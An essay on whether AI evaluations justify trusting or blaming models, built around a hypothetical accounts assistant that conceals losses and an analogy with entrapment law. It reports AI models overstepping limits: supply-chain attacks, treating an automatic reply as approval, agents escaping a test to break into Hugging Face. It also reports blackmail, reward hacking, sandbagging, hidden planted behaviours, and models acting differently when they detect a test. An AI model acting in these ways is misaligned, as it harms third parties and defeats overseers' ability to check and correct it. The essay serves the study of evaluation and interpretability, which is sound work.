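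Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. Some models do mention it unprompted in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the evaluation company Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 per cent at the high setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

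Suppose the accounts assistant hides 55 per cent of its losses when it takes the situation to be real and 5 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of the vendor's runs, the vendor will measure a concealment rate of 30 per cent. If it suspects one on only 1 per cent of real Fridays, its rate in use will be

0.99 × 55 + 0.01 × 5 = 54.5 per cent

so the test result, bad as it is, makes the assistant look much better than it is. The error can also go the other way. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has noticed that its actions there have no consequences.

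### How tests give themselves away

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, calls the cues that distinguish tests from use "regime leakage". They can include the structure and formatting of the instructions, the available tools, and whether anything persists between sessions. Cues that would not be suspicious alone can reveal a test when there are many of them. For example, a simulated company might have no misspelt supplier names, no half-finished correspondence and no invoices older than the current year.

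A system that misbehaves only in real use could pass any number of tests if cues reveal that they are tests, so Santos-Grueiro proposes making those cues harder for a model to use. During extra training, a small program predicts from the model's internal values whether the input is a test, and the training adjusts the model so that these predictions fail. Santos-Grueiro tried this on two models with three kinds of misbehaviour that depended on the situation: agreeing with a user on scientific questions because of who the user seemed to be, writing insecure code when a trigger appeared, and revealing sensitive data. The method reduced the misbehaviour with no measurable loss of performance on the models' tasks. But in the insecure-code case, the misbehaviour stopped even though the program could still detect the cue, and in some runs the misbehaviour disappeared and then returned as the training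 pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method can make such behaviour harder for a model to learn but can't guarantee its removal.

### Entrapment

Courts have long had to judge misconduct that the authorities arranged. In American federal law, an entrapment defence depends on whether the government induced the crime and whether the defendant was predisposed to commit it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the defendant had ordered illegal pornography by post after 26 months of mailings and other communications from the government. The government didn't dispute that it had induced him, so it had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was predisposed before its agents first approached him.

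The evidence from before the investigation was that Jacobson had bought some magazines that were legal when he received them. The Court held that these purchases showed only a "generic inclination" to act within a broad range of conduct, not all of it criminal. It ruled as a matter of law that the government had entrapped him, so the question was not one for a jury.

Jacobson had some disposition to order the material, because he ordered it. He may have been disposed from the start to give in after 26 months of mailings. But the prosecution had to prove that he was disposed to order it when simply offered the chance, which is a much more ordinary trigger. Put this way, the dispute about entrapment is partly about stimulus conditions, like the dispute about simulated losses.

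Testers, unlike courts, can run a model from the same starting point with and without the inducement. Suppose the accounts assistant hides the loss in 60 per cent of runs after reading twenty emails in which a simulated manager praises tidy reports and mocks colleagues who fuss over small losses. If it also hides the loss in 58 per cent of runs without the emails, the tester induced little of the concealment, but if that figure is only 2 per cent, the emails account for nearly all of it.

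Timing also matters less for a model than for a human defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *647. Entrapment* notes that *Jacobson* seems to cast doubt on using a defendant's later crimes to show predisposition. People change, and the government's attention may have changed them. But if a model's weights stay fixed, its behaviour in a fresh session on Friday is good evidence of its dispositions on Monday. This no longer holds if the vendor has trained the model on records of the tests in between.

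Concealment induced in a test is still a reason for distrust if real people might induce it too. If managers at the director's company send emails mocking people who fuss, 60 per cent is the figure that matters to her. The case for blaming the assistant is weaker. We might likewise blame a junior bookkeeper less if her manager had spent weeks encouraging her to hide things, while still moving her to a job without access to the accounts.

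### What a fair test would need

Someone deciding whether to trust a system needs tests whose results carry over to use, and one way to get them is to build the tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had GPT-6 Astra redo the last turn of each conversation. Another language model simulated the computer's responses. Astra took 34 actions that OpenAI's monitor rated as seriously misaligned, such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, took 73 such actions on the same tasks.

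Even these tests differed detectably from real use. A judge model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, although that traffic came from several different models.

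A test of a system also has to include the parts that will be present in use. Turning off the filters is the right way to find out what the model does without them, but a customer who buys the model with its filters is buying a different system. Standing instructions matter for the same reason. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks that had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions but could still be completed safely. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8 per cent of the relevant cases, and in 4.3 per cent when its instructions included the policy on asking for confirmation that users get by default. The policy made much more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the rate from 38 per cent to 7.4 per cent. The rates with the policy are more relevant to a customer, but OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, and none of these rates predicts how often the models would do this in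 ordinary work.

Blame requires more than a result that predicts future behaviour. To deserve blame for failing a test, a system should at least have had an acceptable way to pass it and enough information to tell what was wrong with the alternative. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task in which it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In 20,000 further runs, the instructions included an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would do, and it falsified none. Those 17 runs still count against Astra's reliability, but the case for accusing it of not caring about the harm would be stronger if it had falsified the labels after reading the explanation.

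### An attack that nobody requested

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber activity and gave the model difficult security challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had asked for these attacks. Astra invented identities to deceive simulated developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

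Clearer instructions greatly reduced this behavior. In an earlier round of the evaluation, which OpenAI describes in its system card, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. So Astra sometimes oversteps vague limits but rarely breaks clear ones. A security firm therefore has good reason to distrust it with loosely worded assignments, especially without the classifiers. The finance director has less reason to distrust it with invoices, though she might word her instructions more carefully.

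The result also shows how narrow a reassuring test can be, since Astra attacked one kind of forbidden target but left another alone. After the intrusion into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI tested whether its models would attack off-limits parts of a test system when they got stuck on a hard problem. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4 per cent of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. The newsletter Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the intrusion, who suspected OpenAI of playing "whack-a-mole" with specific misbehaviours instead of removing the drives behind them. OpenAI says that it didn't build training environments to target this test, though its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions generally.

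Whether Astra deserves blame depends partly on what it believed was real. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had rightly concluded that nobody could get hurt, it was more like a player in a war game than a criminal. AISI doesn't know how much this influenced its actions, but notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then took forbidden actions. Astra's belief might excuse it but does little to make it safer, because a model that misbehaves whenever it believes nothing is real becomes dangerous as soon as it is wrong.

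According to Help Net Security, Astra frequently asked for permission before an attack, and an automatic reply left the decision to Astra. In some runs it treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written it. We would think badly of an employee who emailed his manager about a forbidden payment, received an out-of-office message and went ahead. If AI systems can be blameworthy at all, this sort of evidence would matter. But the attacks had no victims, and Astra may have known that, so the case for distrust is much stronger than the case for blame.

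### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models.

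GPT-6.1 Astra had no record with the public that could outweigh its test results. OpenAI also didn't need to be sure that the model would misbehave in use. Even moderately good evidence can justify a delay, because a delay costs a company money, while releasing a model that exceeds its authority could harm many people. People outside OpenAI have less evidence, because the reports omit how often the model failed and how realistic the tests were. They have some reason to distrust that version but hardly any to blame it, since nothing in the reports suggests that it harmed anyone or understood that it was doing wrong.

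The implications for later versions are less clear. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a well-defended simulated company network by December. Like GPT-6 Astra, it took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, but its median time was 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6. This wasn't misconduct, because AISI had set it that goal. But a system that can do this so quickly would do more damage if it shared GPT-6.1's tendency to exceed its instructions. GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 are related but not identical, so GPT-6.1's failures are a reason to test GPT-6.2 for the same tendency, but not to assume that it has it.

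### A test that reached a real company

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Transformer reports that over a thousand agents had found one another on an illicit message board and that hundreds of them coordinated the attack. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

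The agents did real harm during a test, so the common doubt that a system might behave differently where its actions have consequences doesn't apply in the usual way. Under pressure to solve a hard problem, the agents showed a tendency to attack a real outside company. This is a strong reason to distrust those models with similar work, but a much weaker reason to distrust GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says was not involved, although it comes from the same developer and may have had some of the same training.

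If any of the three cases supports blame, this one does, because it had a victim. On the view that blame responds to how much an agent cares about the right things, breaking into a stranger's servers to learn about a scoring system looks like serious indifference to the stranger. But the agents showed indifference only if they recognised Hugging Face as a real company with something to lose, or at least had good reason to. If they thought its servers were part of the exercise, they may have made a terrible mistake without being indifferent.

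Some AI systems have had an excellent excuse for misconduct in a test. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models caused trouble during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Similarly, an actor may kill someone without being a murderer if the props department assured him that his gun was a replica. Any blame he deserves depends on whether he should have noticed that the gun was real, and one can likewise ask whether Claude should have noticed that it was on the open internet.

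AISI also had an incident, while comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. Some agents took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". This time AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising, given that AISI had switched off the classifiers and left the agents free to use the network. If he is right, people who already expected such behaviour have little reason to change their opinion of the models, but they already had good reason to distrust them.

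## Can a model's internals reveal a disposition it has never displayed?

An engineer who knows the molecular structure of a glass can tell that it is fragile without hitting it. The accounts assistant's weights determine how likely it is to hide a loss on any given Friday, so someone who could read them might learn what it would do with a £40,000 loss before it had one. Reading the weights would be most useful for catching selective concealers, which hide losses only in real use and so can pass the vendor's tests.

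The engineer has a theory of how cracks spread and a long record of broken samples to check it against, but the vendor has no comparable theory for the billions of numbers that make up the model's weights. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, therefore seldom try to read a tendency straight from the weights. They usually run the model and examine its activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. Unlike the weights, activations exist only while the model processes a particular input, so someone who studies them is still watching the assistant at work, only at an earlier stage than someone who reads its reports.

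### How a probe works

A probe is a small program that predicts some property from a model's activations. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) explains the method with a probe for truth. Researchers give a model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record the activations for each sentence, and label them true or false. They train the probe only on the activations and labels. If it then labels new sentences correctly, researchers infer that the model represents truth, or something close to it.

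One simple kind of probe needs only averages. Suppose a is the list of activations at one point in the network. Researchers average these lists over inputs that have the property, do the same for inputs that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first to get a direction d. The score for a new input is

a · d = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

and a high score suggests that the input has the property.

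In 2024 Anthropic tried to detect a hidden disposition from the internals of "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to misbehave. Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it said 2024, and this behaviour survived later safety training. Anthropic built a probe of the model's internal activations from two short texts. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. A randomly chosen prompt that would lead to insecure code had a 99.3 per cent chance of scoring higher on the probe than a randomly chosen harmless one. The same method found no such difference in a model without the planted behaviour.

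The probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. But the high-scoring prompts already contained the trigger. Coding prompts dated 2023 got low scores, although the model had the same weights, and so the same disposition, when it read them. The probe detected that something had triggered the disposition, rather than the underlying structure that gave the model that disposition. Someone who didn't know the trigger could have run the probe on thousands of prompts dated 2023 without learning that anything was wrong.

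Anthropic also needed examples of the bad behaviour to test the probe, and it notes that nobody would have them in a realistic case. When it tried 1,000 random directions instead, the best scored 95.3 per cent. This suggests the trigger changed the activations so much that it was easy to detect. Anthropic warns that planting the behaviour may have caused this large change, and that a model that became deceptive another way might not show it.

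### Asking the assistant and checking for a lie

Another way to use a probe doesn't require the trigger. The finance director could ask the assistant whether it would ever hide a loss, and someone with access to its activations could check whether the answer is deceptive. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-playing scenarios, then tested them in more realistic settings.

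*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes for statements that a model believes are false. Most of the training examples were falsehoods about the model's context, but the probes also detected models' false statements about themselves. Nobody could detect these from the outputs alone, because two models can give the same answer, such as denying that they have a hidden goal, when only one of them is lying.

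After the vendor's clean tests, the director was left with a 2.4 per cent chance that her assistant was a selective concealer. Suppose it denies that it would hide a loss, and a probe flags this denial in 90 per cent of selective concealers and 5 per cent of honest assistants. If the probe flags her assistant, the chance that it is a selective concealer rises to

(0.024 × 0.9) / (0.024 × 0.9 + 0.976 × 0.05) ≈ 0.31

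and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 0.26 per cent. The chance of a hidden loss in the next eight months would then be about 0.16 per cent, low enough for her to skip the £200 check of the ledger. The vendor's 10,000 tests couldn't give her that reassurance.

But this works only if the assistant knows what it would do. A man who has never been offered a bribe may sincerely deny that he would take one, and be wrong. Similarly, an assistant that picked up its tendency from text about embarrassed employees might not believe that it would conceal losses, so its denial would be false without being a lie. If the assistant did know and lied about it, the lie would display dishonesty, though not the tendency to hide losses.

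The error rates in this example are also invented, and real ones may change with the circumstances. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari (2026) trained probes on three models' ordinary use of software tools, then tested them in conditions that included attacks. For one model, in the system override condition, three simple measures of the model's uncertainty detected wrong actions better than the probe did. A probe trained on honest invoices might similarly fail when an assistant responds to a supplier's fraudulent one.

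### What steering changes

Steering alters a model's activations while it is running. Researchers choose a direction v that corresponds to some concept and replace the activations a with

a + s × v

where s sets the strength. A positive s adds more of the concept, and a negative one takes some away.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed a direction in a model's activations for each of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories per emotion about characters who felt it. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text.

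They then tested the effect of steering on an earlier version of the model, using a variant of Anthropic's blackmail test. (The final version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone.) Without steering, the model blackmailed someone in 22 per cent of runs. Steering towards "desperate", with a change about 5 per cent as large as typical activations, raised this to 72 per cent. Steering away from "calm" raised it to 66 per cent. Steering away from "desperate" or towards "calm" reduced it to zero.

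Sofroniew and colleagues found similar effects on reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by a trick that defeats the test's purpose. They used seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they steered it strongly away from "desperate", and about 70 per cent of the time when they steered it strongly towards "desperate". In one task, which required adding up a list of numbers impossibly fast, moderate steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat every time. Its text showed no clear signs of desperation, so an observer who read only the text would have missed an important influence on its behaviour.

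Steering also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When a user claimed their paintings predicted the future, the model normally suggested coincidence and faulty memory. When steered strongly towards "loving", it told the user they might be painting with extraordinary intuition.

### Revealing a tendency or creating one

If the vendor steers the accounts assistant towards "desperate" and it hides a loss, the vendor may have created the tendency, as the electro-fink makes a dead wire live. When Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty in *AuditBench*, the models often confessed to misconduct that they had no tendency to commit.

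The results from Sofroniew and colleagues are harder to dismiss in this way, because the unsteered model already blackmailed people in some runs. Its "desperate" activations also tended to be higher on versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail, so the steering probably increased something that already contributed to the behaviour. The fall to zero is weaker evidence than it looks, since steering towards "happy" or "sad" also made blackmail less common. A change may stop a behaviour without affecting its usual cause.

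When a model has never displayed a tendency, it is most useful to ask whether any realistic input would have the same internal effect as the steering. Suppose the vendor finds that an angry email from the director raises the assistant's "desperate" activations as much as the steering did. The steered run then gives some idea of how the assistant would respond to such an email, and the vendor can check by sending one. If no realistic input has that effect, the steered run mainly shows what an altered assistant would do. The vendor can also calculate how likely the unaltered assistant is to write the same report, as Angell and colleagues did with their unsafe versions of models.

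A high "desperate" score also doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant is desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so a high score on Friday might only reflect a supplier's pleading letter. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

To test whether these methods can find an unknown tendency, researchers plant one in a model and ask someone else to look for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, and asked four teams to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found the objective.

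Sheshadri and colleagues turned this exercise into a larger, repeatable test. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

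With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. It used another AI to write many varied pieces of text for the model to continue. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than this one, and steering towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because it produced false confessions that led the investigator to pursue the wrong behaviour. The internal tools helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to investigate, but on average they slightly lowered the success rate with the models trained most strongly against confessing.

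Internal evidence could still be useful for suggesting where to look. One group of models was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with one of these models. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics raised that to 8 by showing topics such as AI governance and criticism of government. The investigator then asked the model about policy until it displayed the bias. Even here, the internal evidence led to a behavioural test rather than replacing one. Some of the tools that used only text did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

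All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so these figures don't show how often an investigator would wrongly accuse a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. These two did badly on some tests unless the input contained a password. The other three had no hidden abilities but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team investigated for up to 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger but also gave false alarms. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two correctly, slightly fewer than it could expect from tossing a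 coin for each model.

Five models are too few to establish an error rate. The first team was also trying to fool the second, while the vendor of the accounts assistant presumably isn't trying to fool anyone. The false accusations still matter, because a vendor that withdrew every product with an odd internal reading might withdraw many honest ones.

Planted behaviours may also differ from those that arise by accident. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that results depend on how researchers planted the behaviours. They studied 19 small models with harmless quirks, using a method that translates activations into the words they make more likely. The method worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76), which suggests that clumsy training had damaged some models and made their quirks harder to read. Training on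 invented documents about a behaviour, by contrast, could leave obvious traces of it in the activations. An accidental tendency to hide losses might therefore be easier or harder to find than the planted quirks.

### Masking a tendency or removing it

Suppose the accounts assistant used to hide 60 per cent of its simulated losses, but reports them all after the vendor retrains it. The training may have removed the tendency to hide losses, or only masked it in the situations the vendor tests. Training can easily affect only part of a problem. After the models in *AuditBench* were trained against confession, they admitted to their planted behaviours much less often but still displayed them more than the original model did.

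One sign of masking is that a change in the input brings the behaviour back. Taylor and colleagues required each sandbagging model to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when it received the password, which could not contain any help with the task. The improvement showed that the model had kept the ability. If adding an irrelevant phrase to an invoice made the retrained assistant hide losses again, the vendor would have good evidence that the training had only masked the tendency. Failing to find such a phrase would be much weaker evidence that the training had removed the tendency, because nobody can try every phrase.

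Further training can also bring a behaviour back. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, though it sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too. The vendor would therefore need to compare the assistant with a similar model that had never hidden losses, for instance by training both on the same examples of concealment. If the assistant went back to hiding 60 per cent of its losses after five examples, while the other model needed 500 to reach that rate, part of the old causal basis had probably survived.

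An assistant that would hide losses only after more training isn't disposed to hide them now. Similarly, toughened glass turns back into ordinary glass if someone heats it and cools it slowly, but until then it is much less fragile. The director should worry more about an input that brings concealment back, because a supplier can choose what to write on an invoice but can't retrain the assistant.

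The vendor could also look for the mask inside the network. If it found a component that seemed to block concealment, it could switch the component off and see whether the assistant hid losses again. It would have to make the same change to a model that had never hidden losses, to check whether the change itself creates the tendency.

Comparing a model before and after training gives less direct evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the version from before its training as an assistant. The two versions' emotion activations had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones, so training preserved much of the earlier structure. Training may therefore have masked a disposition without removing it, but a model could also keep the concept of desperation and lose the tendency to act on it.

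Training may also weaken a tendency without masking it or removing it completely. Wang and colleagues do this deliberately by blending the weights of an original model with those of a version that has a planted behaviour:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original + q × altered

The model has the planted behaviour at full strength when q = 1 and not at all when q = 0. An assistant whose retraining had a similar effect might now hide one loss in 10,000, which a few hundred tests would probably miss.

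### Why interpretability needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't understand a model's internals without studying its behaviour in many different situations. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody could work out from an isolated ostrich feather that birds fly. They also describe research on fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Biologists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body, and didn't realise that prey produces much narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they tested the narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

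Friedman and Duede mainly criticise attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. A probe for truth may have learned to detect what most people believe, because true statements in the training examples are usually also widely believed. One early probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on sentences containing "not". Similarly, a probe for concealment trained on stories about fraud might respond to embarrassment or large sums of money. To find out, the vendor would have to vary the assistant's instructions, tools and earlier conversation, and check whether high scores still coincided with hidden losses.

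This is a good argument for using behaviour to work out what an internal pattern means, but it doesn't show that every model has to display a tendency before anyone can detect it. Engineers know that certain structures are fragile partly because other objects with those structures have broken. If researchers found that an internal pattern led to concealment in hundreds of models, they could reasonably worry about a new model that had the pattern but had never hidden anything.

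A disposition is harder to infer from a network's structure than from a glass's, because separately trained networks may produce the same behaviour in different ways, while glasses of the same type have much the same structure. In its work on sleeper agents, Anthropic used the same two texts for several models but had to calculate a new direction for each. Behavioural tests alone can't expose a model that selectively conceals its dispositions, either. Friedman and Duede accept that interpretability has a role, though they don't think it is the largest one.

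### Whether a known cause is enough for a trait

If researchers eventually find a reliable pattern and the director's assistant has it, Alvarez would presumably treat the pattern like the feature in the librarian's brain, as a basis for prediction but not for calling the assistant dishonest.

None of these experiments refutes her. They mostly concern behaviour that somebody has already seen, since the sleeper agents had written insecure code and Claude had blackmailed people in tests. Even perfectly predicting the first time a model conceals something would only be a prediction, and she allows for predictions.

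Her view that thoughts and feelings can display a trait raises a harder case for her. Suppose a probe shows that the assistant forms a plan to hide a loss, and a filter then stops its report. If that plan is a thought, the assistant may already have displayed dishonesty, and the probe would have detected that display, not just the trait's causal basis. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can settle questions like whether the plan is a thought.

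Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that people can monitor and steer a language model's character traits through directions in its activations. Zare sees this as evidence against character in models, because it suggests that a model's persona is a setting people can adjust and not a commitment the model maintains. But drugs and brain injuries can change people's characters too, so something can be adjustable from outside and still be a character trait. It may matter more that a vendor can make the change easily and reverse it.

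The director can decide how far to rely on the assistant without settling this. Trustworthiness requires a virtue on Potter's account but not on Simion and Kelp's. On either account, a reliable sign that the assistant would hide a £40,000 loss would be reason enough to take the ledger away from it, even if "dishonest" is the wrong word.

Reassurance is harder to get from a model's internals, because there may be many ways for a network to produce the same concealment, and a search can miss the one that matters. Suppose the director thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her assistant has some hidden bad behaviour. She commissions an audit that misses such behaviour 42 per cent of the time, as the best tool in *AuditBench* did, and that never accuses an innocent model. If the audit finds nothing, the chance is still

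(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 per cent.
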